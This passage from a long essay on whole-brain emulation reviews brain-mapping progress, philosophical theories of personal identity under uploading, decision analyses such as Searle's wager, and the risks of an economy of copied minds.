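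Eon's fly also lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which does much of the controlling of the legs. In 2025, researchers at Janelia and their partners released the wiring diagram of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons, including some 33,000 in the cord. By September 2026, enthusiasts were using the diagram to make virtual flies that appeared to play video games or trade cryptocurrency. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code behind these demonstrations and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of them did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the music game Beat Saber had trained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

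### From a grain of mouse cortex to a whole mouse

Eon aims to emulate a mouse brain next and then a human brain, according to Futurism. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's.

The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense wiring map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then sliced and imaged the tissue. The tissue contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Newer projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. One would use two microscopes, each with 91 electron beams, for five years. Imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

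Mapping the whole mouse brain now seems to require only money and equipment, but recording its activity is limited by the way tissue scatters light. Microscopes can pick out individual cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. For most of the brain, modellers will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how to do this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure neurons' activity as well as their structure and chemistry, but nobody has yet shown that what they learn would apply to a mammal.

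Some of the best predictions of mouse brain activity come from models that don't use a wiring map. In 2025, one team trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching films. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to films not used in its training. By the roadmap's definition, the network is a simulation because its connections don't copy the mouse's.

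### Where human emulation stands

The largest sample of human brain imaged finely enough to show every synapse is a cubic millimetre of cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. It is about 0.00007% of the brain, and its images take up 1.4 million gigabytes. Software found about 16,000 neurons in it. When the team published the data in 2024, people had fully checked 104 of them, and each had taken more than three and a half hours.

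At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 150 million person-years, so the company would need software that almost never makes mistakes. Imaging the brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But even at $100 each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Microscopes that image swollen tissue with ordinary light, or use X-rays, may eventually be cheaper, but nobody has used either to map synapses at close to this scale.

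Computers are closer than brain data to what emulating a human brain would require. In the Digital Twin Brain project, researchers ran a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. The researchers had no wiring diagram to copy, so they estimated the connections from brain scans that lump together all the neurons in each cube three millimetres wide, and the result is not a copy of any person's brain.

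A newer project at Stanford has a similar limitation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that scientists there plan to collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers in the first round watch and listen to natural scenes and describe them while scanners record their brain activity from outside the head. Such scanners cannot distinguish single neurons. The model may come to predict brain activity well and help with medical treatment, but it won't contain the neuron-by-neuron organisation that the patient would want the company to copy.

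Preservation is the most advanced step for a patient who is dying now. In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that Nectome's method had won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that an electron microscope could show every synapse. Fixed tissue doesn't have to be kept alive during imaging, so the company could wait decades for better machines. But it can't record from the patient's neurons after preservation. Surgeons can record from about a hundred neurons at once in a living person, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation, which is far too few to determine how the rest behave. Everything else the emulation needs would have to be recoverable from the preserved structure and molecules, and nobody has shown that it is.

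No one has met the full standard even in a small animal. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no species in which researchers have recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and simultaneously. Researchers have recorded about half of the neurons in the worm and about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish, though the zebrafish recordings were too slow to detect each time a neuron fired.

### What success or failure would mean

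Suppose a team copied one fly's nervous system at level 4, and the copy walked, courted, learned and avoided danger as that fly had. This would show that wiring and simple model neurons are enough for a fly's behaviour. It would also count against Godfrey-Smith's claim that replacing living neurons with silicon ones must change what an animal does.

Matching the fly's behaviour would not show that the copy felt anything. A functionalist would expect the copy to behave like the fly, and so would someone who thinks experience requires living cells but a program can imitate what those cells do. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", which requires experience, as a separate criterion from matching behaviour, and leave it out of their technical analysis. They suggest that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that the same mental states can occur in different materials. That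 seems right for memories and skills, which we can test by what an animal does. It is much less convincing for pain, because the copy would withdraw its leg from a hot surface whether or not the heat hurt.

Failure is harder to interpret. The worm models fell short while their builders lacked basic measurements, so their failure is weak evidence that living tissue does something special. A failure is more informative when researchers can trace it to a particular omission, as they did with Usnea. If adding neuropeptides to the fly model corrected its mistakes about feeding, the company would know that it had to preserve and measure those molecules as well as map the synapses. But the improved model would still be a program that could run on the same kind of computer.

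It would be more serious for the company if a model kept failing after researchers had measured everything they could think of and added it to the model level by level. They would then have reason to suspect that neurons do something no practical program can reproduce, and they could discover this in a worm or a fly long before anyone scanned a patient.

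## Whether the upload would be you

Suppose the company gets everything right and the upload is conscious. The patient still has to ask whether it is her.

The philosopher Derek Parfit uses billiard balls to distinguish two meanings of "the same person" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two white balls may be exactly alike, or qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball, so it is numerically identical to the white ball it used to be. People who wonder whether they will be alive next year are asking about numerical identity.

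Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Two different people can therefore share a functional organisation. Even if organisational invariance is true, it implies only that the upload's experiences would be like the patient's.

### Two arguments with opposite conclusions

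Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading kills the person and another that it doesn't. In the pessimistic argument, a machine scanned Dave's brain yesterday without harming it. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave on a computer. It seems natural for BioDave to keep Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave.

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
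2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

A story of Parfit's supports the first premise. A scanner on Earth records a traveller's body and sends the blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. The scanner normally destroys the original body, but a new model preserves it but damages the heart, so the traveller has a few days to live. He talks to his replica over an intercom, and the replica promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. When the traveller pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, so it is hard to believe that they are one person.

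The second premise is plausible because both procedures run the same program on the same computer. They differ only in whether a brain in another room is destroyed, and destroying one person doesn't seem like it could make someone else become that person.

In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job.

1. After each replacement, the patient is the same person as the month before.
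2. If so, the person after 100 months is Dave, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.
3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.
4. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading, in which the whole brain changes at once.
5. So Dave survives instant uploading as DigiDave.

Someone who thinks 1% is too much can consider single neurons instead. Denying the first premise would then mean that replacing one neuron can kill a person, and the ordinary death of neurons may already have killed us without our noticing. One could say instead that Dave dies gradually, but then ordinary life would be killing us too, which is also the objection to Wang's view. Chalmers adds that if Dave is awake throughout and his experience continues, there is a single stream of consciousness, which presumably belongs to one person. To support the fourth premise, he imagines shortening the procedure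 from years to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds no point at which the speed should matter.

The pessimist argues that after instant destructive uploading, DigiDave, the upload, is not Dave, while the optimist argues that Dave survives as DigiDave. These claims contradict each other only if surviving as someone requires being identical with them, which Parfit denies. Anyone who accepts that requirement must reject a premise of one of the arguments. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading himself.

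### What the theories of identity imply

Memory and the body usually go together, so ordinary life rarely forces anyone to decide which one makes someone the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a case where somebody erases Charlie's memories and gives him accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. Either Fawkes is back, or the man is still Charlie, who has lost his memory and is badly confused.

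Theories based on physical continuity favour Charlie. Parfit describes a version in which someone today is the same person as someone earlier if enough of the earlier person's brain still exists and is now theirs, and the continuity has not branched. The parts may change, like the planks of a ship repaired over fifty years. Other philosophers say we are organisms and exist for as long as the organism lives.

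Psychological theories go back to John Locke, who based personal identity on memory. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that an old general may remember his exploits as a young officer but not his boyhood, although the officer remembered it. On Locke's theory, the general would then be the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, but the general would not be the same person as the boy. Modern versions therefore use overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, but they disagree about what must sustain the chain. A narrow version requires the same brain, or some other continuing physical basis for the mind, whereas a wide version accepts any cause, including a scanner.

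Under the closest continuer theory, which Robert Nozick proposed in 1981, a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does.

Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients waking up with the person's memories and character. The person can't be identical with both, and nothing favours one over the other. But if one transplant alone would have counted as survival, it is odd to say that the person dies because a second one also works. Parfit concludes that what matters is the psychological connection rather than identity. He calls this connection relation R, and a person can have it to two people at once.

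The table gives each account's verdict on the patient.

| Account | Destructive scan | Gradual replacement | Nondestructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organism | She dies | She may survive while the rest of her body lives | She is the woman in bed |
| Same brain | She dies | She survives if a slowly replaced brain is still her brain | She is the woman in bed |
| Psychological continuity, wide version | She survives | She survives | Two people qualify, so the theory needs another rule |
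| Closest continuer | She survives as the upload | She survives | She is the woman in bed |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues twice |

### One scan, two uploads

Suppose a company scans a patient without harming her and runs the resulting program on two servers. The patient and both uploads remember signing the consent form, but while she sleeps, one upload talks to her daughter and the other to an old colleague.

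If identity requires having the same brain, the woman in bed is the person who signed the form, and the uploads are new people who began to exist that afternoon. Their continued existence would not mean that she survives her death.

The wide psychological theory has more difficulty. If both uploads were the person who signed, they would be the same person as each other, although only one is laughing with the daughter. The theory's defenders can add that psychological continuity preserves identity only if it doesn't branch. But then nobody is the person who signed, not even the woman in bed, and the scan ended her life without harming her body. A theory that requires the same brain avoids that result, but it implies that the destructive procedure would kill her.

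On Nozick's theory, she is the woman in bed, who has the old brain as well as the memories. If the scan had destroyed her brain, the two uploads would tie for closest continuer and she would be dead. If one server had then failed to start, she would have survived on the other. Chalmers says some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts like this. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) treats that dependence as how the theory solves a problem that no theory can solve without it. The theory gives a definite answer, but it's hard to see why the patient should care whether a second machine in another building is running.

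Parfit wouldn't try to pick the real one, because the person who signed has relation R to all three. Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival", even for the traveller with the damaged heart, who naturally thinks that dying while his replica lives on Mars is almost as bad as simply dying.

The woman in bed might object that she has had a week of her own since the scan. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) has a partial answer, developed for AI systems that exist in several copies. If a self's welfare depends on its goals and commitments, deleting the original straight after a transfer need not harm those interests, because the copy carries on the same projects. As the copies diverge, each acquires something that only it has, so deleting either could do more harm. On this view, if the patient died, she would lose the week but not the forty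 years before it. But the paper allows that theories based on sentience may count each copy separately, and that someone may care about continuing as this particular copy, as the patient may well do.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* also holds that two systems with the same structure have two separate conscious processes, just as two similar brains are not one person. It treats this duplication as a puzzle about identity, not a reason to doubt that either system is conscious.

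Testimony can't settle whether the upload is you, just as it can't with a single upload. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* objects to letting the original's judgement automatically overrule the upload's. That objection seems fair, since the original and the upload would each say the same thing whichever theory of identity was true.

Something like this could happen if the company scanned a patient's preserved brain several times as scanners improved, and eventually revived the brain itself. Chalmers says an optimist could regard this as one person splitting, while a pessimist would say only the revived patient was the original.

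### Doubts about gradual replacement

Schneider, who proposed the chip test, and the philosopher Joseph Corabi are pessimistic about both destructive and gradual uploading. In a 2012 paper, they objected that destructive uploading would require a person to be in a brain at one moment and in a computer at the next, without crossing the space between. Objects don't normally move like that. Chalmers replied that some do, since a university can move to another town by decree and a database can move to another machine. His examples show that the objection doesn't hold for all objects, but it may still hold for people if they are more like livers, which can't move by decree, than like universities.

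Corabi and Schneider thought gradual uploading had the same problem, because there would still be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembled the data and the new mind came into being. Chalmers answered that there is no such moment if each artificial neuron joins a brain that is already working. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, traces the misunderstanding to the word "uploading", which Corabi and Schneider used for sending data to a separate machine and Chalmers used for replacing parts of the brain. Each side seems right about the procedure it had in mind.

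They also argued that if gradual uploading preserves continuous consciousness, engineers could duplicate that continuity by uploading one brain to two places, so continuity would not guarantee identity. Chalmers answered that two growing systems that both worked with the remaining neurons would most naturally count as one system. If they later separated, the person would have split, which is a general puzzle about identity and not one specific to uploading.

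Goldwater rejects the step from gradual to instant uploading for a different reason. Faxing a sheet of paper sends information from which another machine prints a second sheet. Replacing the sheet's fibres one by one sends nothing, so it isn't a slow way of faxing it. A scan, like a fax, sends information, so it can send the patient only if she is a piece of information, as a novel is. A novelist whose manuscript burns can be satisfied if copies survive, unlike a painter whose canvas burns. So a person might survive having every neuron replaced but not survive a scan.

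Goldwater's point about the word doesn't refute Chalmers's reasoning about speed, because a faster replacement still happens inside the same head. But it does show a difference between replacing a brain where it is and building another one somewhere else, which is the "fax" the company is selling.

### The person as a play

Walker accepts the comparison with literature and thinks it helps the case for uploading. In *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011), he uses the distinction between types and tokens. A page that contains the word "the" twenty times contains twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but people can still read *Hamlet*, because the play is a type and any accurate copy is a token of it. Walker says that a person is both a type and a token, and that destructive uploading ends the token but preserves the type.

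In the case with two uploads, the woman in bed is the same token and the same type as the person who signed, while the uploads are only the same type. This explains why she has the better claim to her house, but it doesn't make the uploads impostors or require them to be identical with each other.

Walker thinks losing the token can be worth it. In one example, you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours and lose many of your memories and much of your intelligence. Aliens can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most of the people Walker asked preferred the replica's survival to living on with the impairments.

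The patient would otherwise die, so she would give up less by uploading than people who are not dying. But she gains something only if the survival of the type counts as her own survival. The token is what fears death, and Walker agrees with the pessimist that this token dies. He describes well what the procedure keeps and loses, but she could accept his whole description and still refuse to upload.

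### Whether distance and speed matter

Many people would trust gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this is inconsistent. They suppose that both procedures produce atom-for-atom identical artificial brains. They connect the two through a third procedure, in which a tiny device beside every neuron learns its behaviour and takes over when someone flips a master switch.

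This instant replacement seems to differ from a scan mainly in distance. But even a device beside a neuron is perhaps 10 to 100 micrometres away from it, measured centre to centre. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons is replaced by a device 10 micrometres away, the distances add up to about 860 kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why a few more metres across a room should be fatal. Someone who thinks distance matters has to either name a cut-off or accept that a brain built at an intermediate distance is partly the patient and partly someone new. Wiley and Koene consider both options unreasonable.

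Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about speed. Replacing all the neurons in 100 days requires replacing about 10,000 a second, and doing it in one day requires about a million a second. If the slow procedure preserves the patient and the instant one doesn't, there must be a fatal speed or a range of speeds at which she partly survives. Since the finished brain is the same in every case, they think the simplest view is that speed is irrelevant. On that view, either the scan and the gradual procedure both preserve the patient or neither does. They think both do, and that a person whose original brain also survives has branched into two equal successors.

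Many small steps might still add up to a real difference, as grains of sand add up to a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas people disagree about whether the two ends of this series differ at all. That distinction is fair, but it leaves their argument resting on simplicity, and the argument would fail if the procedures really did differ.

Weber (2024), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, claims that an object can survive gradual replacement of its parts but not replacement all at once. If a garage replaces a car's parts over many years, the owner still has the same car, but if it scraps every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states bring about its own later states. If someone gathered all the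 original matter of a statue that crumbled centuries ago and arranged it as before, the result would be only a replica, because the old statue's state would no longer be causing the new one's in this way.

A toy model shows how speed comes in. An object has 100 parts, and a replacement part counts as new for three units of time before the object has incorporated it. At any moment after the process is under way, the share of the object's next state that old parts cause is

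immanent causation = (100 − 3r) / 100

where r is the number of parts replaced per unit of time.

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Level of immanent causation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |
| All 100 at once | 0% |

In slow replacement, the artificial neurons become established parts of a working brain, which then helps incorporate the next ones. One brain gradually turns from tissue into silicon. In instant replacement or a scan, new parts alone produce the new brain's first state, so one brain ends and another begins. If a person survives only as long as their mental hardware does, the patient could survive the gradual procedure but not the scan.

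This is a good answer to the claim that the procedures differ only in speed. But applying it requires knowing how long incorporation takes, and Weber gives no figure for brains. Suppose surgeons replace a million neurons a second for one day. If a device counts as an old part after one second of work, only about 0.001% of the brain is new at any time. If that takes a day, the whole brain is new at the end. The patient would survive in the first case and die in the second, and nobody knows how to measure the incorporation time.

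Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases of survival, with full survival above some vague threshold. He suggests that half surviving seems absurd because we imagine our future from the inside and can't imagine a borderline case of having an experience. But our inability to imagine such a case doesn't show that it couldn't happen.

The reasoning also appears to imply that anyone who survives gradual uploading would have to replace her hardware piece by piece for the rest of her life, because copying her from her silicon brain to a new machine would be a scan-and-copy procedure.

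### Which of these disputes are about facts

Some questions about uploading are plainly factual, though some of these are hard to answer. They include whether the scan captures the patient's memories, whether her experience continues while her neurons are replaced, and how far her old neurons cause the activity of the new ones.

Other disagreements are about words. Weber and Goldwater disagree about whether gradual replacement counts as uploading, but the answer changes nothing for the person undergoing it. Wiley and Koene say that a person can branch, whereas Parfit says that the person ceases to exist but what matters survives. They could still agree on everything that happens during the procedure. Walker would describe the same events as the loss of a token and the survival of a type.

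It is harder to tell whether the dispute over whether a destructive scan kills the patient is about facts or words. Suppose everyone knows when her brain stopped, what the upload remembers and which states caused which. People who believe in a soul, or some other further fact about identity, think there is still a fact about whether she survived, although no test could reveal it. If her existence consists only in those physical and psychological facts, there is nothing more to discover, and people are deciding which connection between her and the upload to call survival. Chalmers says that whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship seems partly a verbal question in this way, but that the question of our own survival seems to go deeper.

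Even if whether the upload would be you is a question about words, the patient still has to decide which connection to care about, and redefining "survival" won't decide that for her. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that supporters of uploading hold conflicting views. They say uploading is possible because a person is only a pattern, but they want it because they think personal survival matters. Following Parfit, the paper argues that survival matters only if the ordinary, deeper view of identity is true, and on that view the preserved pattern is no reason to think the patient has survived.

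Parfit's view gives the patient a reply, because it lets her care about her children, her unfinished work and the continuation of her memories without caring whether the person who has them is strictly her. The psychologist Susan Blackmore goes further in *She won't be me*, arguing that there is no lasting self even in ordinary life, only a series of brief ones. If Blackmore is right, destructive uploading wouldn't take away a lasting self, because the patient never had one.

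## Whether to upload when the answer is unknown, and whether to want it at all

The patient has to give the company an answer while people still disagree about whether her upload would be conscious and whether it would be her. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which reports the views of Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the roadmap, likens a destructive scan to assisted suicide with unknown odds of success.

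### Searle's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that this uncertainty is reason enough for most people to refuse to upload. He treats the choice as a bet on whether a conscious mind can survive the move to a computer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bets that it can, and Searle bets that it can't. Agar calls this Searle's wager, after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a doubter should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

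| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with any enhancements that leave your brain intact | The same |
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, free of disease and far more intelligent | You are dead, and an unconscious machine has taken your place |

Agar allows that you might be 80% sure Kurzweil is right. He thinks the remaining 20%, or even less, makes uploading irrational.

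That depends on how much better the uploaded life would be. If refusing gives you a life worth A, and successful uploading gives you one worth C, uploading has an expected value of 0.8 × C, which is higher than A if C is more than 1.25 times A. So Agar needs to show that the uploaded life would be less than a quarter better than the life you would give up.

Agar offers two reasons to think so. First, medicine will probably learn to extend life before anyone can upload. He cites the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. People who reach that point have a lot to lose. Second, large gains often matter less to us than their size suggests. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000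 on average. Similarly, modest enhancements would already let people stay healthy, live much longer and learn languages easily, and few of us have desires that only a vast intellect could satisfy. Someone with a vast intellect might even lose desires we value. Agar thinks most parents would find it chilling to learn that they would one day stop caring about their children's welfare.

Agar had also written that the wager required only a non-zero probability that Searle was right. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that this rule is unusable because too many actions carry some risk of death. IEET gives two of his examples, crossing the road and having the brain implants that Agar prefers to uploading. According to John Danaher's account of the exchange in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded the point. Agar then argued that the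 risk was high enough anyway, because well-informed people with no ulterior motive agree with Searle. He imagines an omniscient being who offers you a small sum if your main philosophical convictions are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure of physicalism but wouldn't take the bet.

Danaher complains that this only restates the wager. It also makes the prize small, which is a good reason to decline whatever the odds. The company is offering the patient years of life.

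### Working out the odds

The probabilities below are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the upload is conscious and, if it is, a 50% chance that it is you. The chance of success is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. There is also a 30% chance that the upload is conscious but is someone else, and a 40% chance that it feels nothing. If only the first outcome counts as a gain, uploading pays when

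0.3 × years gained > years given up

with all the years equally good. The last row of the table uses a life expectancy from Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*. They calculate that someone who stopped ageing, and kept the 0.13% yearly risk of death of an American aged 30, would live about 770 years on average.

| Person choosing | Life given up | What success must bring |
|---|---|---|
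| Has four weeks to live | 4 weeks | More than about 13 weeks |
| Has 40 years left | 40 years | More than about 133 years |
| No longer ages | 770 years | More than about 2,600 years |

The wager is therefore much better advice for the patient's healthy daughter than for the patient. Agar accepts this exception and says uploading could be rational for some people with terminal cancer, but he doubts that many such people will exist by the time uploading does. In a review of Agar's book, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls this confidence in medicine "curiously techno-optimistic" (quoted in a discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*). Danaher adds that the decision should depend on which treatments exist when somebody has to choose, not on which technology once looked likely to arrive first.

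The 30% figure also depends on what the patient cares about. If she agrees with Parfit, a conscious upload can count as a success even if it isn't strictly her. Her chance of success is then closer to 60%, and someone with 40 years left to live would need only about 67 years as an upload to break even.

Multiplying probabilities can mislead. Danaher points out that anything looks improbable once you join enough uncertain claims together. If the patient also includes an 80% chance that the scan captures enough detail and a 70% chance that the company survives long enough to run it, the chance of success falls to about 17%. The calculation is sound if each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, but it is easy to count one doubt twice. Someone who put consciousness at 60% because a scan might miss the brain's chemistry has already allowed for a poor scan. The 50% for identity may not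 be a probability at all if survival is partly a matter of how we use words. It would then measure how much she cares about the upload's future, and no discovery could show it to be wrong.

### Avoiding the bet

A nondestructive scan doesn't shorten the patient's life, so Searle's wager doesn't apply to it. Agar opposes it because he doubts that ordinary people could keep a stable peace with uploads whose intelligence kept growing. The more immediate problem for the patient is that she would still be dying. On any theory on which she is the woman in bed, the scan leaves her family with a copy but doesn't help her.

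She could also wait until she has died. Chalmers discusses preserving the brain shortly after death and uploading it later. She would give up no life this way, so even a small chance of success would be worth taking if the price were low and the upload's life were likely to be good. Nectome's 2018 plan began before death, so she would have lost whatever weeks she had left. The evidence could improve while her brain was preserved, but other people would have to judge that evidence and decide whether to start the program.

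### Whether a long enough life outweighs any risk

An upload might last far longer than 133 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of this could outweigh everything else in a person's expected well-being. They don't claim that uploading is likely to work, and they note that an unconscious simulation would be worth nothing to anyone who values only experience.

They also see a problem with relying on length alone. Over centuries the upload would forget most of the patient's life, and she may care less about a future self who shares little with her. In their model, each year of life keeps a share w of the psychology of the year before, and her concern shrinks at the same rate. An endless life then counts as

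w + w² + w³ + … = w / (1 − w)

good years. If w is 99%, that is 99 years, and a 30% chance of it is worth about 30. Forty years in a biological body shrink too, but only to about 33, so refusing is still slightly better. With these odds, an endless upload life beats 40 ordinary years only if w is above roughly 99.1%.

Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore consider making copies. Suppose one simulation of the patient enjoys four good years. Adding a second that enjoys one good year shouldn't make things worse for her. Replacing these with two simulations that enjoy three good years each raises the total from five to six, so it should be better for her. If so, two three-year simulations are better for her than one four-year simulation, and an ever-growing number of copies could more than make up for the fading. On a rival view, splitting is like a lottery over which copy she becomes, so more copies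 add nothing. They reject that view because it implies that adding the one-year simulation makes her worse off.

The patient may still distrust a method that lets a tiny chance of an enormous number of copies determine every decision. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge this worry but reply that people who depart from expected value can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Even so, a healthy person who accepts their reasoning has little reason to hurry. When the possible gain is huge, improving the odds matters much more than losing a few decades of it, and Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that anti-ageing treatments could keep people alive until uploading works.

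### Losing the body

Even if the upload were conscious and were her, Hauskeller (2012) argues in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, it would be a poor sort of immortality. He doubts that it would be either. The only selves we have ever met have bodies, and he thinks an upload would at best be a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". We love people for things like how they hold a knife or sip their tea, and he thinks it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to love a software program even if it were conscious. The upload might not be able to care for itself either.

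Hauskeller makes the point with Kurzweil's story of Jack, a man who replaces his body part by part. Kurzweil says that Jack still has the same silly grin after getting a cochlear implant and a better memory. Hauskeller replies that the grin is surely gone once Jack is a program.

This is a strong objection to life as a bare program, but a weaker one to the upload with the artificial body. McKeown and Lawrence (2021) take opposite sides in *Does a Mind Need a Body?*, but neither insists on a human body. McKeown thinks many physical forms could count as bodies, and Lawrence says that a mind needs some host but no particular one. Lawrence compares the mind to a chick embryo moved to another shell, which might grow into a slightly different chick. With an artificial body, the patient could recover a grin and perhaps a taste for tea. She would have to decide how much difference she could accept,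 and her family would have to decide whether they could love her in the new body. Hauskeller probably underestimates them, since people already love relatives whom illness or injury has greatly changed.

### An economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson asks what would happen if employers could copy workers as brain emulations, which he calls "ems". Suppose a lawyer earns $200 an hour and an emulation of her costs $1 an hour to run (both figures are invented). Whoever controls the emulation can profit by running more copies. The copies compete for clients, so their pay falls until it barely covers the cost of running them. Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within about a factor of four of that cost once around 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs.

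In Hanson's scenario, ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies made at the start of the working day that end or retire by its close. Hanson thinks ems would regard a spur's end as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, not as a death. The spur may find this harder to accept than the em that continues.

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to be ems. They would be poor, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. But most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, whom the market has selected partly for working hard and staying cheerful, so their contentment is weak evidence about how the patient would feel. She probably wouldn't be among them and would have to live on savings. Running slowly, Hanson's cheap form of retirement, might suit her,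 since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of normal speed, a year of her experience would cost no more than at normal speed, but a thousand years would pass in the outside world.

The book assumes that emulations arrive when other AI is less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, because AI already does a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a whole fly. If AI does the jobs more cheaply than uploads, employers will have less reason to exploit uploads, but uploads will have fewer ways to pay for their own hardware.

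The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) expects "a large majority of ems" to be slaves in effect. He thinks most people will feel little sympathy for them, and that their makers will choose docile people to copy. An employer could start a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to see how hard they can work, and then threaten every later copy with pain if it does less. Caplan isn't troubled by this because he doesn't believe ems would be conscious, but that can't reassure someone who hopes to wake up as one.

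In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that total control of workers has suited simple jobs that owners could easily watch, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. Complex jobs need motivated workers, and wages near subsistence leave an owner little profit. Even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, around 10% in the Roman Empire.

Hanson is more convincing about typical jobs, but he concedes that total control would be efficient for some jobs, and that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill them all. The patient therefore can't take much comfort from the typical case, because if someone willing to enslave her copies obtained her scan even once, most of the copies that remembered her childhood could be slaves.

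### Whoever controls the hardware

People could also abuse uploads for reasons other than profit. One reader of Caplan's post imagines a religious group obtaining a copy of someone it considers a sinner and running that copy in an endless hell. Gizmodo's report on Sandberg's concerns covers editing, instant erasure and illegal copying, as well as who would own a brain scan and whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time. If the company slowed the patient's upload to save money, her grandchildren might grow up in what felt to her like an afternoon.

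These dangers change the calculation for a dying person. She has little life to lose, so the main reason to refuse is the chance of a life worse than none. Suppose that nine in ten successful uploads have a good life, and the tenth has a life ten times as bad as the others are good. The average value is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so she should refuse even with a week to live. The chance that the upload is unconscious doesn't change this answer, because it reduces the chances of a good life and a bad one in the same proportion.

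Supporters of uploading know about the risk. IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* accepts that hackers would always threaten uploads, but replies that people can abuse any technology. The writer would want uploads to have strong encryption, a tracking device and a way to erase themselves if stolen. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think publishing emulation software openly would make it safer if engineers can secure the computers that run it, but might make things worse if they can't.

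### Reasons to want it

The simplest reason to upload is to avoid dying of old age or disease. An upload has no biological body to age or get sick, and the computer it runs on can be replaced when it wears out. This could appeal even to someone who has no interest in superintelligence and only wants to see her grandchildren grow up.

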